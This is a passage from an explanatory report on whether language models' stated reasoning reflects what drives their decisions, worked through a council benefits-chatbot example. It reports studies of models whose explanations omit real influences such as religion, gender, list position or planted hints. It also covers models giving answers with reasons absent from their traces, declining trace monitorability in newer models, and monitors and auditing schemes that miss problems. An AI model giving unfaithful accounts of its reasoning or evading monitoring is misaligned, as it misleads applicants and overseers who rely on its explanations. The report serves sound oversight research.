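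The researchers counted only the pairs in which the decision changed. Random variation should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so a clear imbalance is evidence that the attribute affects the decision. They called the influence unverbalised if the traces cited the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of these cases.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion. Its traces cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applicants with identical finances, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one but said good credit outweighed it for the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only that application. Some models also favoured women, applicants with names associated with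 Black Americans, or Spanish speakers in hiring, typically by 3 to 5 points.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. They had to filter out edits that changed more than the intended attribute. Changing a name to test for gender, for example, can easily change the apparent ethnicity too. Some odd combinations remained after filtering, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia.

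In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) start from odd behaviour and work back to a cause, rather than starting with a list of suspected causes. Their system collects 30 responses to each real user prompt, and an AI investigator looks for something unexpected. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 edited versions of the prompt. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2 in total.

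In one case, a user asked for a short story about two television shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity may have had some effect, but the show's position clearly affected the choice too, and the trace didn't mention it.

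### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Testing individual facts does not measure how informative a model's explanations are in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Harry Mayne and colleagues, proposes a measure based on prediction. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help somebody predict what the model will do in similar cases. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
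2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar case, and predicts how the first model will answer that case.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation.
4. The tester runs the first model on the similar case and checks both predictions.

Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG, is the improvement divided by the largest improvement that was possible:

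NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 93% would also score 0.30, because it removes 3 of the remaining 10 percentage points of error. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

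Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most questions described a person and asked for a yes-or-no judgement about their health, income or job. The second question in each pair used another real record that differed from the first in no more than two details. Five predictor models tried to predict the tested model's answer to the second question. Seeing the tested model's explanation of its first answer improved the predictions for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

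Despite these averages, about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. The rate was highest for the smallest models and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the leading commercial ones in the published breakdown. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it should avoid taking active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle in its first explanation should have led to the same choice both times, and the explanation didn't mention gender, the only detail that had changed.

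Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The replacements gave an NSG of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is some evidence that a model can report information about itself that an outsider lacks. The advantage is small, though, since a capable outsider's guess about why the model answered as it did would have provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

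NSG can be low because the model is inconsistent, even if its explanations are good, since nobody can reliably predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For one Qwen model, perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have produced an NSG of 77.8%, while its explanations achieved 35.6%. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to write shorter traces. NSG fell in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models had become less consistent.

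They also found that reading the trace made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate when the change in the facts caused the original models to change their answer. These are the cases a rejected applicant cares about most. An explanation that helps people predict more refusals may not help them find out what would lead to an approval.

### When people make the predictions

The evidence that explanations help people is weaker. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw a starter question and GPT-4's answer, guessed how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, and then guessed again after reading its explanation of the first answer.

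Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They also had more time to think before the second guess, so the explanations may not have caused all of the small improvement in accuracy.

The volunteers' accuracy rose from 76% to 82% on follow-ups that added background facts to the original question, but fell from 56% to 54% on follow-ups written by GPT-3.5. Explanations worked best when they stated a rule that the volunteer could apply to the new question. Some explanations misled volunteers. For example, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one volunteer who had first predicted correctly took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, and changed to a wrong prediction.

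The volunteers felt much better informed after reading the explanations but were hardly any better at predicting the model's behavior. A caseworker shown similar explanations might check fewer files while making about as many mistakes. The study is small, though, and GPT-4 is an old model.

The explanations helped language models much more than they helped people. On average, they raised a weaker predictor model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. On the questions the volunteers answered, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A high score from an automated predictor is therefore poor evidence that explanations would help a caseworker.

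The form of the explanation may also matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a later paper by Hong and Roth (2026), a predictor model tried to guess three small models' answers to questions about a passage. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points. Their first paper found no clear difference between the two. One model's reasoning also helped predict the other models' answers, by about 18 points on average compared with 24 for its own. Much of the reasoning's value therefore came from information about the passage that would have helped anyone answer the question.

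Automated predictors can also ignore the explanation and solve the task themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using models that sort texts into categories. Predictors that saw only the task description and the category names still scored above 70% on several datasets. The researchers had balanced the cases so that always giving the correct category would score 50%. To score higher, the predictors must also have made some of the same mistakes as the model they were predicting.

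Hiding the category names created another shortcut. A useless explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label beat every real method for explaining a model through concepts. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases where the model makes mistakes, using several predictors, and adding a deliberately uninformative explanation for comparison.

### The dispute over hints and predictions

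Mayne and colleagues think that hint tests are becoming obsolete. The tests only work if hints sway the model, a weakness that developers are trying to remove. If a model ignores every hint, the tester has no explanations to judge. The hints are also artificial. For example, a hint may say that the user stole the answer key, which few caseworkers would tell a chatbot.

The first objection applies best to questions with a correct answer that the model already knows. On questions of opinion and judgement, Gema and colleagues found that the answers of fairly recent models still followed the user's views 43% to 58% of the time. A decision about benefits can involve both kinds of question. A hint has little room to influence whether the model finds that an applicant meets the savings limit, but plenty of room to influence whether it finds "exceptional hardship".

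*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) gives a better reason not to rely on hints alone. Hase and Potts rewarded models for traces that helped a predictor. Training improved the score by about 35 points on planted hints, but improved accuracy by only about 2 points on more general changes to the question. The two scores are not directly comparable, but a developer could clearly train a model to do very well on hint tests without making its other explanations much more informative. The improvement did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. Before the training, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones.

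NSG has a different weakness, which is that a reason can predict a decision without causing it. Suppose the council's chatbot refused people with high incomes, and most of them also had high savings. The explanation "savings are too high" would help people predict most of the refusals and so would get a good NSG, even though income was the cause. Using pairs of real records makes this more likely, because related facts tend to change together. Mayne and colleagues also say that NSG describes average cases, so it can't guarantee that any particular explanation is safe to rely on. Researchers haven't yet worked out how to apply it to long, open-ended answers.

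The newer results are less encouraging than the original NSG study. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the prediction test on unusual behaviour in real conversations, using explanations from Qwen3-8B and the larger, more recent Qwen3.5-397B. They tried five predictors, up to Claude Opus 4.8. The predictors did no better with the models' own explanations than with the conversation alone. When the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

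The researchers also looked for signs that models have special knowledge of themselves. They trained two small models on the same data about one of them, and the model learning about itself predicted no better than the other. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues' result, which came from different models writing explanations without special training, but it is a reason to be cautious about a small advantage.

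The main results probably differ largely because the tasks differed. An explanation such as "the patient's age was decisive" is easy to apply to another patient in the same table, while a strange mistake in a long conversation may have a cause that the model's explanation never mentions. The hardship grant looks more like the patient table, which is a point in favour of NSG. But the published figures may not apply to the council's own chatbot, since neither study tested the explanations of the newest closed models.

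### A test plan for the hardship grant

The council can run its own tests on the grant case. It should send the original file about 20 times to see how often the chatbot refuses. Then it should lower the savings to 5,900 and, in a separate test, change only the postcode.

| Change | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Savings fall from 6,200 to 5,900 | Advice switches to approval | The savings figure affects the advice, as the chatbot said |
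| Savings fall from 6,200 to 5,900 | Chatbot still refuses | Something else is enough to cause a refusal, or the chatbot misapplied the limit |
| Savings stay at 5,900 and only the postcode changes | Advice stays the same | No sign that these two postcodes matter in this case |
| Savings stay at 5,900 and only the postcode changes | Advice changes, but the explanation doesn't mention the postcode | A hidden influence, so the explanation is unfaithful |
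| Savings stay at 5,900 and only the postcode changes | Advice changes and the explanation mentions the postcode | A disclosed influence, which the council would still have to justify |

For the first edit, the council should take 300 from the applicant's ordinary savings, leave the back-payment of 500 alone, and correct the total everywhere it appears. Otherwise the chatbot might be responding to an inconsistency in the file. A switch to approval at 5,900 wouldn't show the chatbot's exact cutoff, so the council should also try 5,999 and 6,001.

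The postcode test should use savings of 5,900 because the chatbot may refuse every applicant with savings of 6,200, whatever their postcode. Testing at 6,200 could therefore miss a postcode prejudice that affects people below the limit.

Twenty runs can reveal only large effects. If the chatbot never refused in 20 runs at 5,900, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 14%. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. The council could use the same thresholds for the savings test. They would be much too crude for testing the postcode, where even a 3.7-point effect, like the one in the loan experiment, could harm many applicants.

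To find a smaller effect, the council could take 400 past applications and make two versions of each that differ only in postcode. Suppose the advice was the same for 380 of them, the chatbot refused only the first version in 16, and only the second in 4. The difference in refusal rates would be (16 − 4) ÷ 400, or 3 percentage points. If the postcode had no effect, each of the 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would happen only about 1.2% of the time. That is decent evidence of an effect if the council chose the two postcodes in advance. If it had compared ten pairs of postcodes and reported only the most striking, it would need a stricter threshold, such as 0.5%. Staff should then read the explanations in the 20 changed cases to see whether any mention the postcode.

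The council could also calculate an NSG by asking other models to predict the chatbot's advice on the edited files. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes a usable prompt, which tells the other model to predict the AI's behaviour and "not to answer the question yourself". That instruction may not be enough, since Poché and colleagues found that explicitly telling predictors to simulate another model generally made them less accurate. Caseworkers' predictions would be more informative than another model's, because caseworkers will be reading the explanations.

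The savings test might well confirm that the chatbot gave its real reason, even if the refusal was wrong. The council could expose the mistake with one more edit, changing the source of the 500 payment from the benefits office to an employer and leaving every amount the same. The applicant would then not qualify under the council's rules, but a chatbot that never received the page on disregarded savings would probably refuse both versions. The unchanged advice would show that the chatbot was ignoring where the money came from, but only someone who already knew the rule would think to run this test.

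## Judging what developers reveal of the reasoning trace

The council can edit an applicant's file and rerun the chatbot whenever it likes, but it can read the reasoning trace only if the developer allows it. A trace for the grant refusal might have mentioned an unexplained deposit from the benefits office. Whether the caseworker could have seen that depends on whose model the council rents and which settings it uses.

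### What users see today

Users of Anthropic's Claude models never see the raw trace. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, customers can get at most a summary written by a different model. By default, current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty field instead. A council that kept the default settings would pay for all the hidden reasoning but receive only the final answer.

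Asking the chatbot to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may not work, because Anthropic's system can refuse such requests as "reasoning extraction". Customers can have many refused requests retried automatically on another model, but not these, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

Each response also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers decrypt when the conversation continues. The council could keep this copy in its provenance record, but an auditor would need Anthropic's help to read it.

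OpenAI and Google also appear to withhold raw traces from ordinary users. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) rated all three developers only "partial" for outside access, a rating they give when, for example, a developer provides summaries instead of full traces. The rating describes each company in general, so a council using GPT-6 or Gemini 4 would still have to check its exact model's settings.

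### Why developers withhold traces

Davies and Bearman accept two reasons for secrecy as legitimate. Competitors could train their own models on the traces, which is known as distillation, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic says in its documentation that summaries help in "preventing misuse". The reason it gives for leaving out the summary as well is that the answer starts to appear sooner. Customers can choose to see the summary, but no setting reveals the raw trace.

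These are good reasons not to publish every trace, but weaker reasons to withhold traces from a few trusted auditors. Without the traces, outsiders can't reproduce a developer's test results. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend access for qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received raw reasoning traces from several developers for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026. Google DeepMind says it may share raw traces when a specific safety question justifies doing so. These arrangements concern severe risks from the most advanced models, so they would not help, for example, a rejected grant applicant. A large public buyer could still ask for similar access for its auditor when negotiating a contract.

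### What the final answer leaves out

Users who see only the answer can miss a lot of what the reasoning trace contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares traces with visible answers from the earlier hint study's experiment on 12 open-weight models. The comparison covers 10,506 responses in which a model chose the wrong answer a hint had suggested. Software searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

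| Where the words appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The reasoning trace mentioned the hint in 9,222 responses, and the answer omitted it in 63% of those. Someone reading only the answers would have found the hint mentioned in about a third of all responses, compared with 88% for someone who also read the traces.

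The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used a hint word in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers.

The overall figure probably exaggerates how much a caseworker would miss. Many of the answers were a single letter, so they left out all the reasoning, not just the hint. The word search was also crude, since it counted words such as "source" and "pattern", which a long trace may contain for unrelated reasons. Young's earlier study used a more careful method on nearly the same responses and found that 69.7% of traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 88% here.

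Some answers also gave a reason that the trace did not contain. One medical question came with a hint that diabetic patients are less likely to get mineral deposits on a catheter. DeepSeek-R1's trace contained the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. Its answer followed the hint and included the explanation that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up. A reader without the trace would probably have taken this explanation for the model's reasoning.

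Summaries reveal less than the trace but more than the answer, and this experiment did not test them. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas", which might not include a passing remark that an old note in the applicant's file mentioned fraud.

### Visible, faithful and useful traces

Even if the council could read every raw trace, it would need separate evidence that the traces were accurate and that its staff could use them. Li and colleagues distinguish four properties that a claim about a trace might be about.

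| Property | Question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can the reader see any of the reasoning? | A trace, summary or explanation is available |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation behind the answer? | The activations contain the stated step, and changing them affects the answer |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers trace the behaviour to a small part of the model? | Changing that part changes the behaviour predictably |
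| Behavioural monitorability | Can a particular reader use the trace to detect a particular problem? | The reader does better than a simple baseline on new cases |

Some researchers confuse visibility with interpretability. A readable trace establishes only visibility, but Li and colleagues cite a survey by Barez and colleagues in which about a quarter of papers on reasoning traces treated the written reasoning as evidence that the model was interpretable.

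The study of security flaws, in which a jury of models failed to recognise most of the incorrect analyses, found a little evidence that the traces were faithful. The researchers neutralised a pattern in one model's activations that was associated with spotting a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised random patterns. The difference is small, and they could not compare the two verdicts in 23 of the cases.

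The jury's grades matched the human reviewer's for 25 of that model's 59 analyses. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched 31. The sample deliberately included a large share of cases that automated judges had got wrong, so the jury would probably do better on ordinary ones.

The study of false expert endorsements had the opposite result. The monitor succeeded, but the researchers could not find where in the model the endorsement took effect. They copied activations from a run without the endorsement into a run with it, then measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer recovered:

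restoration = (preference after copying − preference with endorsement) ÷ (preference without endorsement − preference with endorsement)

If the preference was 3 without the endorsement, −1 with it and 1 after copying, restoration would be (1 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5. A part of the model that carried the endorsement's influence should show more restoration where the endorsement had changed the answer than where it had not. Only one of seven tests found this difference, and it disappeared in follow-up tests. About 73% of the traces mentioned the endorsement, but the researchers could not confirm that the endorsement had worked as the traces described.

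### A licensing statement for the grant chatbot

Li and colleagues propose a "licensing statement" that records which links are supported, unsupported or assumed, along with the property claimed and the conclusions that the evidence allows. A conclusion is licensed if tests support every link it needs. It is conditionally licensed if at least one of those links is untested and tests support any others. It is not licensed if tests fail to support one of the links, even if the results are only inconclusive.

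Suppose the council has the chatbot's final explanation but no trace. It runs the grant case 20 times with savings of 6,200 and gets 20 refusals, then 20 times with savings of 5,900 and gets 20 approvals. It also gives caseworkers 20 wrong refusals to review, and those who see the chatbot's explanation catch no more of them than those who don't. Its statement might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
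| Intended use | Telling the applicant why the chatbot advised refusal; helping caseworkers catch wrong refusals |
| Material examined | Final advice and explanation, with no trace or summary |
| Scope | One version of the chatbot; one application for the savings test and 20 refusals for the caseworker trial |
| Link: the savings figure affected the advice | Supported by the switch from refusal to approval |
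| Link: nothing else affected the advice | Assumed; the council could test this by changing the postcode and other facts |
| Link: the explanation helps caseworkers catch errors | Unsupported, because the trial found no improvement |
| Licensed | "The savings figure affected the chatbot's advice on this application." |
| Conditionally licensed | "Savings were the only reason for the chatbot's advice." |
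| Not licensed | "Caseworkers can use the explanation to catch wrong refusals." |

This format makes it harder for the council to present a readable explanation as a safeguard. However, a link can be called "supported" on weak evidence. In Li and colleagues' own example, the monitor's link counts as supported because it classified 22 selected cases correctly, even though a rule that didn't use the trace did equally well. A useful statement needs to include the number of cases and the baseline, as the longer version of theirs does.

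### Five indicators for developers to publish

The council can test its own application, but it can do little to test the model underneath. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators that developers should publish, each tied to a condition that must hold for reading traces to be useful oversight. They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and gave all three the same marks.

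| Indicator | Question | What the developer would disclose | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Does the model still need a written trace for complex reasoning? | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | Can a person follow the trace? | An average readability score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the model's reasoning? | Results from several kinds of test, before and after the final stages of training | Partial |
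| Detection | Does monitoring catch harmful behaviour? | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much does the trace help the monitor? | Results with the trace alone, the model's actions alone, and both | Full |

For example, if a monitor caught 60% of harmful actions from the model's actions alone and 85% when it could also read the trace, the uplift would be 25 percentage points. The three companies use different tasks and measures, so a buyer cannot directly compare their uplift figures, even if the companies get full marks for uplift.

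Davies and Bearman conclude that developers can feasibly publish all five indicators, because each has been reported by at least one developer. The audit gives this only limited support. It shows that some reporting on every indicator is possible, but four of the five are not fully reported by any of the three developers.

Choosing the indicators also took a good deal of judgement. In the original version, 21 candidates were scored from 1 to 5 on criteria such as informativeness and ease of verification. Access to traces scored 22 out of 25 and design details only 17. Davies and Bearman included design details anyway, because a model might produce a trace without needing it.

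The faithfulness results would probably be the most useful to the council. Even if a model's trace were readable and a monitor reliably caught sabotage, the trace could still omit that an applicant's postcode had affected the model's advice.

TNW (2026) reports that in July 2025 about forty researchers, including some from each of the three companies, called for standard tests of how well people can monitor traces. They wanted developers to publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

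### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows that a developer may disclose unfavourable results. It describes "a substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well the model's reasoning trace supports monitoring, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the tests. A second model reads Astra's trace, its actions or both, then answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The score depends on two rates:

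score = share of true cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that detected 80% of the influenced answers and cleared 90% of the others would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flagged every answer would score 0, because it would clear none.

Monitors that read only the trace scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces that often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty traces more often. Most of the gap closed when both models wrote longer traces, but it persisted on "Patient Opinion", a set of health questions. In that set, a deliberate change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace looked independent of the change.

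On the same health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did, even though the traces had become less informative. A council that moves to a newer model cannot assume that its traces or answers will reveal as much as the old model's did, so it should repeat its hint tests after every upgrade.

OpenAI released the model despite these results. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the results show the need for audit methods other than reading the trace. The company also says it won't accept further decline beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. Davies and Bearman reasonably take the release as a sign that damage to a developer's reputation may not be enough to preserve useful traces.

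Google DeepMind's statement about Gemini 4 Argon is milder. Davies and Bearman quote the company as saying that monitoring is "more challenging compared to past models", but that the trace remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Google publishes detailed results for readability, detection and uplift, but its safety reports do not systematically include faithfulness tests. Users therefore have better evidence that Gemini's traces are readable than that they are accurate.

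### Reasoning outside the written trace

A model can also do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes "latent reasoning" designs, in which a model reasons entirely within its internal state. If these designs replaced text-based reasoning, one of the strongest current means of oversight would disappear. The 25 experts the institute interviewed disagreed about whether this will happen.

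Davies and Bearman say no leading model has been confirmed to use such a design. Press reports suggested that Astra has a "looped" architecture, which keeps the written trace but lets the model do more reasoning without it. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this, but it has said that the range of tasks Astra can complete without any trace is "greatly expanded".

This would make little difference to the simple comparison in the grant case. It would matter more for a decision about "exceptional hardship", where the model might weigh the applicant's debts, health and family circumstances. The caseworker could see a short, sensible trace and still not know which facts had determined the decision. The council could still change those facts and rerun the case, but it would have fewer clues about which ones to change.

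Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues have proposed that developers report "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can perform without producing readable intermediate steps. Users could treat an increase as a warning that the trace might now cover less of the reasoning, even if it looked the same.

### Auditing traces in pieces

In TRUST, the auditing system with a public ledger from Huang and colleagues, no auditor sees a complete trace. This might make developers more willing to agree to outside audits. A language model breaks the trace into goals, strategies, tactics, steps and operations, and records which pieces depend on others. Software checks simple operations, language models check some of the judgements, and people check the hardest ones. Several auditors vote on each piece, and a weighted total determines whether the whole trace passes.

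In the grant case, software could check that 6,200 − 6,000 = 200, and a language model could compare the savings figure with the bank statement. A welfare specialist could judge whether every deposit should count, provided that the question appeared in the trace.

Voting helps when auditors make different mistakes. If three auditors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

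0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If none of the three has heard of the rule on disability back-payments, they will probably all make the same mistake, and a vote will not correct it.

TRUST had a modest advantage in the experiments. On 200 traces with known errors and correct steps, its accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of language models. When the researchers reversed 20% of the votes to imitate bad auditors, accuracy fell to 63.4% for TRUST and 61.4% for the majority vote. Huang and colleagues say that the advantage grows as more votes are corrupted, but in this test it shrank from 3.7 percentage points to 2.0.

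In a separate trial, 15 doctoral students helped audit solutions to 10 school maths problems. TRUST scored 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, compared with 0.77 for people working without it. Ten problems are too few for much confidence in the difference. In a test of whether models favour their own reasoning, TRUST was only 34.1% accurate, while one model working alone reached 60.9% despite strongly preferring its own traces.

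The payment scheme has a weakness too. In Huang and colleagues' example, an auditor earns 6 for a correct vote and risks a penalty of 8 for a wrong one, with at most a 50% chance of having to pay it. An honest person who is right 70% of the time would earn at least

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0 per piece

If 80% of the pieces were sound, an auditor who approved everything without reading it would earn at least 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 4.0. Huang and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest planting known errors to catch such auditors. The process is also slow, because breaking up a trace takes five steps of up to 90 seconds each before anyone votes.

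A provider would also have to supply the raw trace. The audit would mainly determine whether the steps in the trace were sound, not whether they had produced the answer. The grant chatbot's trace could pass easily, because an auditor who saw only one of its steps would have no reason to object.

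## Putting explicit rules and probabilities around the model

The council could use a language model only to read the documents and fill in a form, and leave the decision to a separate procedure that people can inspect. People can then read the reason for a decision from the procedure instead of reconstructing it afterwards. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) notes that Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a computer program in 1986. A language model adds the ability to take the facts from ordinary documents.

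### The hardship grant as explicit rules

Suppose the applicant's file contains a letter from the benefits office as well as the bank statement. The model fills in three fields and quotes the words it used for each:

| Field | Value | Words in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Total savings | 6,200 | "Closing balance 6,200" |
| Payment to check | 500 | "Benefits office 500" |
| Type of payment | Back-payment of disability benefit | "arrears of your disability benefit" |

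The council's software then applies three rules:

1. Disregard any back-payment of disability benefit. This removes 500.
2. Subtract the disregarded amount from total savings: 6,200 − 500 = 5,700.
3. Recommend payment if the result is no more than 6,000, and refusal if it is more.

The software recommends payment. If the model had entered "wages" as the type of payment, the caseworker could find the mistake by reading the letter. If the council had left out the rule about disability benefit, a welfare adviser could notice the gap before anyone applied, because the list of rules is short and the same for every applicant. The council could also describe the procedure truthfully in its letter, which it could not do for the chatbot's reasoning.

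The rules also need to cover missing facts. Without the benefits letter, the type of payment would be unknown, and countable savings could be either 5,700 or 6,200. Those figures fall on opposite sides of the limit, so the software should prompt the caseworker to ask the applicant about the payment. If total savings were 7,000, the applicant would be over the limit either way, and the caseworker would not need to ask.

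Encoded rules can also check a decision somebody else has made. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) applies them to food assistance in California, where the notice sent to the applicant is often the only public justification for a decision. A similar check on the council's letters could flag any refusal that gives total savings but no figure for disregarded payments.

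### Requiring a quotation for each judgment

Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, built a system that combines explicit rules with a language model to check medical bills. Software checks the fee rules, such as how often a doctor can charge for a blood sample. The language model judges whether the doctor's notes support each item, and it must quote the relevant passage. If the quoted words don't appear in the notes, the software discards the judgment and can't approve the bill.

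Four small open-weight models were each tested on 36 invented cases, for a total of 144 results. The system got 111 right, compared with 118 when the same models handled the whole case in one step. It wrongly approved 6 bills, compared with 16 for the one-step approach, but one medical model accounted for most of that improvement.

The quotation rule caused some of the lost accuracy. Across two versions of the system, it discarded 21 judgments, 19 of which were correct. It is also a weak test of relevance, since a single matching letter or digit can pass. At the council, a caseworker would have to look at the file whenever a judgment was discarded, which takes time but does less harm than a wrong refusal.

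The benefit was clearer when the rules stated what the notes had to contain. All four models then found more of the 14 items with missing information. The best result rose from 11 to 14, and the worst from 0 to 5. The council could similarly require evidence of a disability back-payment to name the payer, the benefit and the period it covers.

### Rules with exceptions

Rules become harder to apply when their exceptions have exceptions. Simpson and colleagues, who work for a company that sells rule software, wrote an imaginary law for spacecraft crews to test this. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt in every case. An applicant therefore meets the requirement if

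(500 hours and a licence) or (aged 60 or over and not orbital) or (1,000 hours)

A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence qualifies, but Claude Opus 4.6 usually rejected this applicant. In March 2026 it got 61 of 68 cases right. The researchers ran the other seven ten more times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. Each time it made a mistake, it rejected someone who qualified. A prompt meant to fix this reduced wrong rejections from 7 to 4 but produced 20 wrong approvals.

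By April, the model was making this mistake in only about 1.5% of cases, though its name and version number had not changed. Newer models may well make even fewer. The rule software's more durable advantage is that its behaviour changes only when somebody edits the rules, so the council's March tests would still be valid in April.

### The Glassbox Framework

Fixed rules work well when the facts are clear, and a Bayesian network can represent the uncertainty when they aren't. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. For example, an arrow from employment to income means that the chance of having an income depends on whether the person has a job. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. When evidence arrives about one variable, the network recalculates the probabilities of the others.

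Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes putting such a network between the language model and the decision. The Glassbox Framework has three layers:

- **Governance.** Experts and officials choose the variables, arrows and starting probabilities, and decide who can change them.
- **Inference.** A language model proposes values from the documents, and the network tests whether they fit together and calculates the result. If they conflict, the system asks the language model to look again at specific evidence.
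- **Accountability.** The organisation keeps a record of each step, so that an applicant can challenge a particular variable or probability.

Leonelli illustrates this with an invented application for benefits:

| Variable | Language model's reading | Network's assessment | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Unemployed, high confidence | Consistent | 0.91 |
| Income, initial reading | Unclear, low confidence | Flagged for another look | None given |
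| Residency | Confirmed resident | Consistent | 0.97 |
| Contributions | 18 months confirmed | Consistent | 0.88 |
| Income, after another look | None received | Consistent | 0.83 |
| Eligibility | None | Inferred from the rest | 0.87 |

The initial reading suggested that the applicant was unemployed but might have a regular income. The network assigned this combination a low probability, so the system sent the language model back to sources such as bank statements and freelance contracts.

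Leonelli doesn't publish the network's probability tables, so nobody can recalculate the 0.83. The recommended method is virtual evidence, which lets the language model's reading shift a probability without fixing it at 0 or 1. Rabaey, Tench and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence*, work through an example in which the network starts at 0.3 and a text reading supports the statement with a strength of 0.8:

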